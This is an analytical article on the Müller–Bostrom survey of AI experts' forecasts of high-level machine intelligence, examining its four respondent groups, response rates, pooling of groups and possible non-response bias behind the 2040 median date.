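# Response rates and sampling bias in the Müller–Bostrom survey of AI experts

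## The survey, its four groups and its results

In the Müller–Bostrom survey, the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2012 and 2013. Its best-known result is 2040, the median answer for the year by which machines would have an even chance of being able to do most human jobs. Writers on AI have often quoted this result as the view of AI experts in general. The survey received 170 responses to about 549 invitations, and two of the four groups came from conferences that the authors had organised or hosted. How well the responses represent the wider field depends on whom the authors invited, how they combined the replies and who replied.

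### Purpose and procedure

The survey grew out of a disagreement that Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Some people worried that highly capable machines would arrive within a few decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the subject or treated it as science fiction. Earlier polls had reached only small samples from specific groups. The invitation told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book about machines far more intelligent than people. That book, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), included the survey's dates in its opening chapter, two years before the full paper came out.

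Müller and Bostrom stress that they wanted to "gauge the perception" and not to obtain well-founded predictions. They knew that forecasts of AI had a poor record and tended to land about 25 years ahead, whenever anyone asked. They still drew a practical conclusion, that experts expect superintelligence within a few decades and think it could well turn out badly, which is reason enough to study its impact now. That argument can survive poor forecasts, but it does need the respondents to be a fair sample of experts. (The authors add a more modest version that does not lean on the survey at all.)

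The questionnaire was online and by invitation only. Each person received an email with a personal link to a one-page form, a reminder after ten days without a reply, and a last reminder ten days later. The personal links kept outsiders from answering and let Müller and Bostrom see who had replied. They could not get individual addresses for the Greek association, one of the four groups, so they wrote to its members' mailing list and could not tell which members had answered.

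Müller and Bostrom kept the form to four questions to encourage replies. Respondents first ticked the research approaches that might contribute most to highly capable machines. This question came first partly to make them think about what building such machines would involve before they estimated when it would happen. They then gave dates for the arrival of such machines, estimated how likely it was that machines far beyond human performance would follow within two years and within thirty, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Three short items on expertise and discipline followed, with space for a comment.

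### What the respondents had to date

The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine "that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Müller and Bostrom coined the term because existing phrases, such as "human-level intelligence" or "singularity", might provoke resistance or tie the questionnaire to one camp. Bostrom's book keeps the abbreviation but expands it as "human-level machine intelligence", a phrase the questionnaire had avoided.

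The definition was ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified "most", which could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions that most working people have. Several respondents raised the same problem in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. One pointed out that the target is easier to reach if "researcher" counts as a single profession than if it splits into hundreds, and asked whether a system built for one profession would qualify. This respondent thought machines might already have reached the target on a loose enough reading. Some of the spread in the answers may therefore come from respondents giving dates for different events, and a better sample would not have removed it.

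Later surveys use the same abbreviation, HLMI, for a harder milestone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine could match a typical person in most professions and still fall well short of this definition, so a later date in the newer survey does not by itself show that its respondents were less optimistic.

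Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI existing, assuming that science would continue without major disruption. These are the respondent's 10%, 50% and 90% dates. The form offered every year from 2012 to 5000 and a box for "never".

The published 50% date for a group is the median of its members' individual 50% dates. It does not mean that half of the group expected HLMI to exist by then, because a person whose 50% date is 2040 thinks it equally likely that HLMI will not exist by 2040.

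### The four groups

The PT-AI group consisted of people who had attended "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received the questionnaire in November 2012. About 15 of the 88 people in the group came from a workshop on the Web and philosophy, and a number of those 15 did not respond. Müller and Bostrom describe the group as mostly theoretical in outlook and often critical of large claims about easy progress, and say that its members had done little technical work. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, was a keynote speaker at the conference.

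The AGI group attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence and one on its impacts and risks. Researchers who pursue general ability directly call their field "artificial general intelligence", while most AI researchers work on specific problems. Müller and Bostrom organised the conference on impacts and hosted the other. They announced the poll at the meeting and carried it out about ten days later. The vast majority of the group did technical work, and Müller and Bostrom describe its members as committed to the view that AI research should return to pursuing general intelligence.

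The EETN group consisted of the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The association had about 250 members when the request went out in April 2013.

For the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom took a ranking of AI authors by total citations from Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They removed those who had died, added names to bring the list back to 100, and looked up professional email addresses on the web. Members of this group work mostly in technical AI. They are senior and older than the average academic, and many are American.

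People in the PT-AI and AGI groups knew who was writing to them. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in the EETN and TOP100 groups had never heard of them, and they saw this difference reflected in the response rates. A few people belonged to more than one group. Each received one questionnaire, but Müller and Bostrom counted the response in each of that person's groups, so the 170 responses come from somewhat fewer than 170 people.

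As a group, the respondents were familiar with AI. Of the 170 respondents, 107 came from computer science, 20 from philosophy, and 14 from psychology or cognitive science. On average, they rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on a scale from 0 (none) to 9 (expert).

### The results

| Group | Invited | Responded | Response rate | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
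|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four | about 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The bottom row gives the pooled medians, which are the middle answers when all responses are combined and counted equally. The AGI group has the most weight because it has the most responses. The paper's abstract gives a range of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance, which is exactly the range of the four group medians.

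The 29% in the TOP100 row is the share of the hundred most-cited authors who answered. They gave only 17% of all the responses (29 of 170), so the pooled dates mostly reflect the other groups' answers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, a summary by a research group that runs later surveys of AI researchers, lists the PT-AI response rate as 43%, but 43 is the number of people who answered. It also gives the TOP100 group the pooled dates, which moves that group's 50% date from 2050 to 2040. Both the original paper and Bostrom's book have 2050.

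Müller and Bostrom quote medians because a few very late answers pull the mean far from where most answers lie. The pooled 50% date has a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Respondents could choose a year centuries away but not one before 2012. With about 160 numerical answers, one person changing their answer from 2040 to 5000 would raise the mean by about 18 years and barely change the median. Means can also hide differences between groups. The AGI and TOP100 groups have means of 2073 and 2072, although their medians are ten years apart.

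The median is unaffected by how far after 2040 an answer falls, so the headline figure does not show the long tail of late dates. Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers, which give no year, from both the medians and the means.

### Who is on the list, and who replies

A sampling frame is the list of people who could be invited to a survey. The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who were invited but didn't answer.

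Suppose a street has 100 residents, 40 of whom volunteer, and a surveyor writes to all 100. The list of residents is the frame. If 60% of the volunteers reply and only 30% of the others do, the surveyor hears from 24 volunteers and 18 others. The response rate is 42%, and volunteers make up 57% of the respondents, compared with 40% of the street. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes an analysis of American data that found a similar pattern. People who volunteer answered surveys at higher rates than people who don't, so surveys overstate volunteering.

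For an average or a percentage, the size of the error follows from a short formula:

bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

On the imaginary street, 58 of the 100 residents did not reply, and 16 of those 58 (about 28%) volunteer, compared with 57% of those who replied. The bias is 0.58 × (57% − 28%), or about 17 percentage points. If volunteers and others had replied equally often, the difference in parentheses would have been zero and the low response rate would not have caused any bias. There is no such simple formula for a median. The bias in the 2040 date depends on how many of the missing answers would have fallen before that year and how many after it.

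A response rate of 31% is therefore weak evidence in either direction. It is not unusually low: an analysis of 199 surveys that Grace, in *FAQ*, cites in defence of later surveys of AI researchers found a median rate of 26%. Nor do higher rates reliably bring better estimates. AAPOR_PLACEHOLDER

(Correction: the bracketed placeholder just above is a drafting slip of mine and should be deleted. The paragraph continues here.)

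*Response Rates* (2022), an overview by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), reports that the least biased surveys have in some cases had lower response rates than pollsters would like. Bias depends on whether the people who didn't respond held different views from those who did. Müller and Bostrom made a small attempt to find out by pressing some of the non-respondents for answers.

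Müller and Bostrom wrote to everyone on four existing lists rather than drawing names at random from a register of AI experts, so a researcher on none of the lists had no chance of taking part. Even if all 549 people had replied, the results would have described only two sets of conference participants, one national association and one citation ranking.

### Representative and correct

Whether the sample represents expert opinion is a separate question from whether that opinion is correct. J. Mark Bishop, a respondent, raised the first question in the PT-AI comments. He suspected an over-optimistic bias unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who actually work in AI.

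Bostrom warned in his book that the samples were small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population", but he considered the unreliability of subjective opinions the greater weakness. He also thought that a 10% chance of HLMI still not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low, a disagreement with the respondents that a better sample would not have settled.

Experts in a field may not be good at predicting its future. Grace and colleagues describe their own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A participant in *Superintelligence reading group 2 forecasting AI*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, similarly remarked that being excellent at baking cakes does little to qualify someone to predict the future of the cake industry.

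An unrepresentative sample could even give a more accurate forecast than a representative one. People who work on artificial general intelligence may expect it early because optimists choose that work, or because they understand its prospects better than their colleagues do, a possibility also mentioned in the reading group's notes. The survey provides no way to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a pooled figure that draws heavily on such people will differ from the opinion of the field as a whole.

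## How the choice and pooling of groups shaped the 2040 date

The survey's four groups were not drawn at random from a defined population, such as a country's registered voters, so their pooled median does not estimate the middle answer in any such population. Although each group's median describes that group, the pooled median also depends on how many people came from each one, and therefore on things like the size of a conference. If Müller and Bostrom had written to the 300 most-cited authors instead of the top 100, the pooled date could have changed without any expert's opinion changing.

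The groups disagreed about more than dates. In the AGI group, 46% ticked whole brain emulation (reproducing a human brain in software) as a promising route to HLMI, while nobody in the TOP100 group did. The AGI group's median estimate was a 90% chance that machines would far exceed human performance within thirty years of HLMI, while the other three groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. The pooled median was 75%, at least 15 percentage points from every group's median.

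### The weight of each group

Because every response counts equally, a group gains influence when more of its members reply.

| Group | Share of invitations | Share of responses | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 16% | 25% | 2048 |
| AGI | 20% | 42% | 2040 |
| EETN | 46% | 15% | 2050 |
| TOP100 | 18% | 17% | 2050 |

The AGI group's share of the responses was double its share of the invitations because its members were the most willing to answer. The EETN group received almost half of the invitations but provided less than a sixth of the responses.

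The two groups from conferences that the authors had organised or hosted supplied 68% of the responses. That share alone does not explain the early date, because the PT-AI group's median was within two years of the medians of the EETN and TOP100 groups, most of whose members probably did not know the authors. Only the AGI group's median was clearly different. Of that group's 111 members, 7 had attended only the conference on impacts, and the rest had attended the meeting for researchers who want to build general intelligence.

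### How the pooled median comes out at 2040

The pooled median can be 2040 even though three of the four group medians are 2048 or later, because it is the year by which half of all the answers fall, not an average of the group medians. Early answers from the PT-AI, EETN and TOP100 groups count towards that half too.

Suppose that 44 of the 72 AGI answers and 43 of the 98 answers from the other groups were 2040 or earlier. These numbers are invented but fit the published medians. That is 87 of 170 answers, just over half, so the pooled median is 2040. If the four groups had equal weight instead, and the other three had the same share of answers at 2040 or earlier, the AGI group's 61% would count for a quarter of the total and the others' 44% for three quarters. The total would be 48%, just under half, so the median would move to a later year. How much later depends on where the next answers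 lie. If many people chose round years, the median could stay at 2040 under a range of weights and then jump to 2045 or 2050.

The groups' published medians limit how far reweighting could move the pooled 50% date. No group had more than half of its answers before 2040, and all four had at least half by 2050, so the pooled date must lie between 2040 and 2050 whatever weights the groups receive. The published date of 2040 is at the start of that range, so new weights could move it up to ten years later but not earlier. Without the AGI group, the pooled median would lie between 2048 and 2050, whatever the weights of the other three.

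By the same reasoning, the pooled 10% date must lie between 2020 and 2024, so the mix of groups hardly affects it. The pooled 90% date can lie anywhere between 2065 and 2093, so the mix can affect it much more.

### What other weights suggest

The published tables are enough to reweight the means almost exactly, but not the medians. The table below also shows averages of the group medians for comparison.

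| Weight of each group | Average of the four median 50% dates | Average of the four mean 50% dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 2045 | 2081 |
| Equal | 2047 | 2084 |
| Share of invitations | 2048 | 2087 |

With the survey's own weights, the average in the middle column is 2045, five years later than the actual pooled median, so the column is useful mainly for showing the direction of the change. Giving the AGI group less weight makes the date later. The means also get later, and the first row reproduces the published mean of 2081. But a few very late answers dominate the means. The EETN group's mean, based on 26 responses with a standard deviation of 200 years, has a standard error (a rough measure of how far chance could shift it) of about 39 years, which is far larger than a six-year change in the overall mean.

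Neither alternative set of weights is clearly right. Equal weights give a conference audience and a national association the same importance for no particular reason. Invitation weights would give the 26 EETN responses 46% of the total weight, each counting about six times as much as an AGI response. They would also depend on the length of each list, and the TOP100 list's length was just a round number.

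An exact weighted median would require the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they had put the raw data on a companion website, but its results page, PT-AI's *ai polls*, now refers readers to the paper. Luke Muehlhauser listed an archived copy of the data file among his sources when he reviewed forecasts of HLMI in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. A calculation from that file could replace the range of 2040 to 2050 with a single year for each set of weights, though it could not show which weights to use.

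The group medians are imprecise. The standard deviation of the 50% dates was 110 years in the TOP100 group, the lowest of the four, and 144 years in the AGI group. If the 29 TOP100 respondents were a random sample from a larger population of authors, a 95% interval for that population's median would run from about the 9th-earliest to the 21st-earliest of their answers. Chance could therefore account for some of the ten-year gap between the AGI and TOP100 groups, and the two-year gap between PT-AI and TOP100 means very little.

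Double counting adds a smaller uncertainty. Someone who belonged to two groups should count in the median of each, but is counted twice in the pooled median. Müller and Bostrom do not say how many such people there were. If there were ten, removing the duplicates would shift the midpoint of the ordered list by at most five places, which might not change the year. Müller and Bostrom also could not tell which members of the Greek association (EETN) had answered, so they could not match those responses to people in the other groups. An EETN member who had attended the Thessaloniki conference could have answered twice, although Müller and Bostrom thought people were unlikely to fill in the same questionnaire more than once.

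### Why AGI researchers expect HLMI sooner

The usual explanation for the AGI group's early dates is self-selection. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argues that a person's view of when AI will arrive depends partly on knowledge and partly on other things, such as temperament. People who start out optimistic are more likely to enter AI, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to choose AGI research. Experts will therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if given the same knowledge. The argument applies only to the extent that forecasts depend on personal judgement rather than on a method others can check, as they mostly do in this field.

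Who chooses to join a field can bias its median estimate even if no one reasons badly. For example, nine equally well-informed students might give estimates from 2030 to 2070 in steps of five years, with a median of 2050. If the three most optimistic go into AGI research, a poll of AGI researchers will have a median of 2035. The median of the other six will rise to between 2055 and 2060, so the gap between the two groups will be larger than the bias in either.

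Sam Freed, one of the survey's respondents, wrote in comments that PT-AI published of having no reason to be in the field of human-like AI without being "strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future".

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, applied the argument to this survey. He noted that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, by which he meant the TOP100 group, and that the largest group came from a specialised area whose researchers might be predisposed to expect HLMI early. He conjectured that experts outside AGI would be more cautious, and ran his own survey to test this.

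Outside the survey, some evidence comes from a collection of published predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) describes how she and a colleague sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. They read each prediction as a date by which human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Grace found that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The median for all predictions made since 2000 was 2042. Like the survey's 2040 date, it depends on how many people from each group were included.

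The gap of 18 years is nearly twice the gap between the AGI and TOP100 groups, but there is little evidence for it. AI Impacts counted 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000. It sorted them quickly, relying on the field knowledge of a colleague who probably already knew some of the predictions. People who choose to publish a prediction may also differ from people who answer a questionnaire. In a rough comparison in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, surveys gave dates up to 23 years later than public statements by similar people. The predictions are also less independent than one would expect from their number. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a chart of published predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one series of interviews.

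A difference between groups does not show that the group with earlier forecasts is biased. Grace gives two other explanations. AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is near before others do. Or they may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people commonly do. Bostrom likewise thought that practitioners tended to overestimate the advantages of their own "pet project or technique". A forecaster should give the AGI group more weight if expertise explains the difference, and less if the cause is selection or optimism about one's own work.

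Grace looked for signs of each explanation in the spread of the MIRI predictions. Optimism about one's own project might shorten every estimate by the same fraction. Selection should make the AGI predictions look like the early part of the AI predictions. Greater expertise might lead people to give a narrower range of dates, or to rule out dates that less informed people still consider possible. The three patterns looked too similar to tell apart, and all roughly fitted the data. Grace still found it hard to imagine that selection explained none of the gap. AI Impacts used the gap of about two decades as a probable upper limit on the selection bias between AGI and AI researchers, since the other explanations could also account for part of it.

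The survey's dates are similarly ambiguous, because either better-informed specialists or enthusiasts might answer as the AGI group did. The group's median date for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2022, is no earlier than the EETN group's and only two years earlier than the TOP100 group's, but its 50% and 90% dates are earlier than theirs. Compared with their colleagues, the AGI group's members did not think HLMI could arrive much sooner, but they were more confident that it would not take very long.

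Other AI researchers may feel pressure in the opposite direction, toward later dates. Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, who complained that concern for respectability had made his colleagues wary of ambitious goals. If researchers who remember earlier embarrassments give later dates than they otherwise would, part of the gap comes from excessive caution outside the AGI group.

An earlier poll suggests that this community does not always give early dates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave an anonymous paper survey to participants at the 2011 Winter Intelligence conference in Oxford. They received 35 responses, a rate of 41%, and the median 50% date was 2050. Müller and Bostrom remark that these respondents were a bit more guarded than those at the 2009 AGI conference, despite a significant overlap between the two audiences. The 21 respondents to the 2009 poll gave a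 median date of 2040 for a machine that could pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in conversation.

The 2011 result is the same as the TOP100 group's, so an audience with a strong interest in AGI can give a later date. The result is weaker evidence about AGI researchers themselves. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) describes the event as a conference on the impacts of AGI and reports that only 44% of the respondents did related technical work, whereas the vast majority of the 2012 AGI group did technical work. The 2011 question also used the term "human-level machine intelligence" without the later survey's definition in terms of professions. With 35 respondents in one poll and 21 in the other, a ten-year difference could easily arise by chance.

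### The case for using the TOP100 group alone

Muehlhauser avoided the problem of weights by reporting the TOP100 group's dates and leaving out the pooled ones. He found that most surveys about HLMI had at least one of three faults: the participants were mostly not AI scientists, they were mainly HLMI researchers or enthusiasts, or they had not been chosen by an objective criterion. In his view, only the TOP100 group avoided all three. He also wanted someone to repeat the survey every three or five years, trying hard to raise the response rate and perhaps asking the 300 most-cited authors.

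This approach requires the TOP100 group's own median dates, 2024, 2050 and 2070. AI Impacts instead lists the pooled dates, 2022, 2040 and 2075, for the group and credits them to Bostrom's book. The table in the book's 2016 paperback has the right dates, but the TOP100 row is directly above the combined row, so someone probably copied the wrong line. Another possible explanation is an error in the 2014 hardback that the paperback corrected. The wrong dates also appear in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, from September 2014, and in the table of AI Impacts' later overview of surveys.

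The mistake hides the effect of pooling. It makes the most-cited authors (the TOP100 group) seem to agree with the AGI group on 2040, so the pooled median looks like the view of the field's leading figures. The TOP100 group's correct median is 2050. Its 90% date, however, is five years earlier than the pooled one, so its medians cover a narrower span of years.

The TOP100 group has an objective membership criterion, but its members were not necessarily the people best placed to judge the pace of AI in 2013. Müller and Bostrom ranked authors by citations over all years, so a paper from the 1980s could count as much as recent work, and researchers with long careers had an advantage. Citations measure how much other researchers used someone's work rather than how well that person knows how quickly the whole field will advance. Choosing this group also does not remove self-selection, since AI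 Impacts expects people who enter any part of AI to be more optimistic than equally informed people who do not.

The EETN group arguably meets Muehlhauser's conditions too, because the Greek association admits only published AI researchers and has no particular commitment to AGI. Its median 50% date was 2050, the same as the TOP100 group's, which lends that date some support. Its median 90% date, 2093, was 23 years later than the TOP100 group's.

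## Who answered, who did not, and which answers were counted

Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in AI, and 71 did not reply. Across all four groups, about 379 people did not reply. Even with a sound rule for choosing its members, a group can give a misleading median if the members who reply expect HLMI earlier or later than those who do not.

### Why the response rates differed

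Response rates ranged from 10% in the EETN group to 65% in the AGI group. Müller and Bostrom attribute the differences to their acquaintance with the people polled. That explanation fits the results, as both conference audiences replied at higher rates than the two groups made up mostly of strangers. Timing probably mattered too, since the AGI group received the poll about ten days after their conference and the PT-AI group more than a year after theirs.

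The workshop on the Web and philosophy probably also lowered the PT-AI group's response rate, because its roughly 15 participants were presumably less interested in the future of AI. If none of them replied, the rate among the other 73 people was 59%, not far below the AGI group's.

Müller and Bostrom could reach the EETN group only through a mailing list, so they could not address members by name or send reminders only to those who had not answered. A message to a list is also easy to ignore. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 250 members read it, so the response rate among those who did may have been well above 10%.

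The invitation may have influenced who replied as well as how many. In the letter to the TOP100 group, Müller and Bostrom appealed to the recipients' prominence, promised that the form would take only a few minutes, and gave the full title of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. They had avoided terms such as "singularity" in the questionnaire, but the book's title partly undid that precaution. People who found the subject absorbing had more reason to reply than people who thought it was nonsense.

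Müller and Bostrom warned that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they asked people to respond even, or especially, if they thought the exercise misguided. They received 29 replies from a hundred people, far fewer than they had said they needed.

### Did sceptics stay away?

Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had given a keynote at the PT-AI conference, refused to take part. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, in a reply that Müller and Bostrom quote with his permission. He called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire a waste of time. They describe his reply as characteristic, and were concerned that people who think HLMI is unlikely, or a confused idea, were less likely to respond. If so, the missing answers would mostly have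 been late dates or "never", and the published medians are too early.

One refusal hardly affects the median. Each extra late answer moves the midpoint of an ordered list by half a place, so 20 more respondents with views like Dreyfus's would have moved the pooled median ten places toward the later dates, and 20 people are only about 5% of those who did not reply.

Some sceptics did respond. When asked about research approaches, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". In the comments that PT-AI published, an anonymous respondent wrote that AI would go nowhere worthwhile until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. J. Mark Bishop, who also cited Dreyfus, wrote that he could not seriously envisage an algorithm with the understanding needed to combine many professions, so he had to answer "never" to the question about dates.

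The 17.8% is a poor count of sceptics, however. Only seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% date. Unless some left that question blank, at least 23 of the 30 who ticked "no method" also gave a year by which they thought HLMI was as likely as not to exist. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave, though one would be expected if the box had picked out those who thought HLMI impossible. Some people may have meant that no single method would be enough. Tom Ziemke, another respondent, complained that most of the questionnaire made sense only for believers in HLMI. He asked for an option to say that the aim would never be achieved, so he evidently did not think the existing box served that purpose.

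Even an accurate count of the sceptics who answered would not show how many stayed away.

### How much bias a low response rate allows

In the example of the street, the bias was the share of people who did not reply multiplied by the gap between respondents and non-respondents. The same formula applies to the share of sceptics. If 18% of the respondents and 40% of the non-respondents were sceptics, then at the survey's overall response rate of 31%, the bias would be 0.69 × (18% − 40%), or about −15 percentage points, and the true share of sceptics among those invited would be 33%.

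A high response rate limits the error when respondents and non-respondents differ. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give the example of a survey of spending on clothing. Respondents spend an average of $201 a quarter and non-respondents $501. The respondents' average is $15 too low if the response rate is 95%, and $120 too low if it is 60%. But if the non-respondents spend $228, the error at a 60% response rate is only $10.80.

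Another version of the formula gives each person some chance of replying, instead of dividing people into those who always reply and those who never do. Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, writes it as:

bias ≈ correlation × spread of the chances of replying × spread of the answers ÷ average response rate

A weak link between optimism and willingness to reply can shift the mean a good deal because the answers are so spread out. In the TOP100 group, the response rate was 29% and the standard deviation of the 50% dates was 110 years. If the members' chances of replying had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of −0.2 with their dates (both invented figures), the respondents' mean date would be about eight years earlier than the mean for the whole group.

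Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected 959 estimates of non-response bias from 59 studies and found very little correlation between the size of the bias and the response rate. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reanalysed these data and found a somewhat stronger link. Tourangeau puts the correlation at −0.19 for individual estimates, so higher response rates went with slightly smaller biases. For a study's average bias, it reached −0.55 in some versions of the analysis. Wagner (2017), in *Response Rates and Responsive Design*, quotes Brick and Tourangeau's conclusion that response rates may not predict bias very well but are "far from irrelevant". Hendra and Hill (2019), in *Rethinking Response Rates*, again found little relationship and questioned whether American evaluation studies need their usual target of an 80% response rate.

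A higher response rate does not always change a survey's results much or make them accurate. The National Research Council describes a comparison of a five-day Pew poll with a 25% response rate and a longer, more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 items and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. A Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate still produced an estimate of poor health 19% below the census figure.

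People who take HLMI seriously were probably more willing to answer the Müller–Bostrom survey, which is a reason to suspect bias towards early dates. In this respect, the survey is more like those that overstate volunteering than like a general opinion poll. The same concern would apply at a response rate of 50%, though the bias would be smaller.

### Worst-case limits on the medians

The number of missing answers limits how far they could move a median, whatever those answers would have been. In the AGI group, 72 of 111 people answered and 39 did not. The median of all 111 answers would be the 56th in order. If all 39 missing answers were earlier than every answer received, the 56th overall would be the 17th of the 72 received. If all 39 were later, it would be the 56th of the 72. The median for the whole group therefore lies between the 17th and 56th answers received, a range slightly wider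 than the middle half of them.

When fewer than half of a group reply, the missing answers outnumber those received, so the median for the whole group could take any value. The PT-AI group fell just short of half, with 43 answers and 45 missing.

The answers still limit the possible share of a group that would give a particular year or earlier. The table assumes that half of each group's respondents (rounded up) gave the group's median 50% date or earlier.

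| Group | No reply | Limits on the median of everyone invited | Possible share of everyone invited at or before the published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 45 | None | 25% to 76% |
| AGI | 39 | 17th to 56th of 72 answers | 32% to 68% |
| EETN | about 224 | None | 5% to 95% |
| TOP100 | 71 | None | 15% to 86% |
| All four | about 379 | None | 15% to 85% |

On this assumption, 15 of the 29 TOP100 respondents answered 2050 or earlier. The share among all 100 authors would be 15% if none of the other 71 would have done so, and 86% if all of them would have.

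Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to report this kind of uncertainty. They object to the usual margin of sampling error because it ignores bias from non-response. Their alternative, for an estimate of a share placed at the midpoint of its possible range, is:

total margin of error = ½ × √[(response rate)² ÷ number of answers + (1 − response rate)²]

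With 29 answers and a response rate of 29%, the total margin is about 36 percentage points, nearly all of it from non-response. Chance alone would give a random sample of 29 a standard error of at most 9 points.

These limits are deliberately extreme. Nobody expects that all 71 missing authors would have given dates before 2050, or that all of them would have given later ones. Narrowing the range requires some information about what they thought, and Müller and Bostrom tried once to get it.

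### The follow-up of non-respondents

Müller and Bostrom randomly selected 28 non-respondents, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100 group. They pressed each one by personal email to respond, explaining that a reply would help them understand bias. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction, towards early dates. They also left out the EETN group, which accounts for well over half of the missing replies. They considered it very similar to the TOP100 group and could not tell which of its members had answered.

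Three people answered. The authors compared these three people's dates with those already collected from the same group. In the table, a minus sign means the new respondents gave earlier dates.

| New answers | Compared with the group's | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (one person) | Mean | −12 years | −9 years | −2 years |
| PT-AI (one person) | Median | +8 years | +55 years | +169 years |
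| TOP100 (two people) | Mean | −19 years | −47 years | −138 years |
| TOP100 (two people) | Median | −9 years | −25 years | −40 years |

Müller and Bostrom wrote that such a small sample "forbids confident judgment", but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did.

Adding these differences to the published figures gives the new answers, or their average. For the TOP100 group's 50% date, the mean and the median both give 2025 (2072 − 47 and 2050 − 25). The form offered no year before 2012, so if the two answers average 2025, neither can be later than 2038. Both people therefore gave dates at least 12 years before the group's median of 2050.

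The PT-AI row does not add up in the same way. It describes one person, so calculating from the mean and from the median should give the same year, but for the 50% date the results are 2083 (2092 − 9) and 2103 (2048 + 55). The two calculations agree on 2031 for the 10% date and differ by only four years for the 90% date, at 2245 and 2249. A misprint of +55 for +35 would explain the discrepancy, since both calculations would then give 2083. That year also fits the paper's statement that this person's date was earlier than the mean and later than the median.

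On either reading, the person's 50% date was at least 35 years later than the group's median, and their 10% and 90% dates were also later than the corresponding medians. Since the medians are the survey's main results, this answer gives some support to the worry that non-respondents would have given later dates, though it is only one person's answer.

The two TOP100 answers are weak evidence in the other direction. If non-respondents held the same views as respondents, each new answer had a 50% chance of being earlier than the median, and both would be earlier 25% of the time. If only 30% of non-respondents were that early, the respondents would overstate the share of early answers by 0.71 × (50% − 30%), or 14 percentage points, and the true median for the hundred authors would be later than 2050. Two early answers would still occur 9% of the time, so they are less than three times as likely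 without the bias as with it. If the same percentages apply to the PT-AI group, its one late answer reduces that ratio to about two.

More replies to the follow-up would have helped, but perhaps not enough to detect bias. If all 17 TOP100 authors in the follow-up had answered and their views had matched the respondents', five or fewer would still have given estimates earlier than the median about 7% of the time by chance. In the clothing example with a 60% response rate, Groves and Couper calculate that a follow-up needs seven non-respondents to detect the $120 error but 304 to detect the $10.80 one.

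The follow-up had a low response rate too, at 11%, and the National Research Council considers high response rates critical in studies of this kind. People who agree to respond after a personal email may resemble the original respondents more than they resemble someone who, like Dreyfus, refuses on principle.

### The "never" answers

Müller and Bostrom counted 2 "never" answers for the 10% date, 7 for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date, and excluded them from the published figures. A median, unlike a mean, can include such answers, because it depends only on the order of the answers and "never" comes after every year.

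A respondent who ticked "never" for the 90% date may be only mildly sceptical. Someone who thinks HLMI will probably arrive by 2060, but sees a 15% chance that it is impossible, will never reach 90% confidence. Leaving out such respondents makes the group look more certain than it was.

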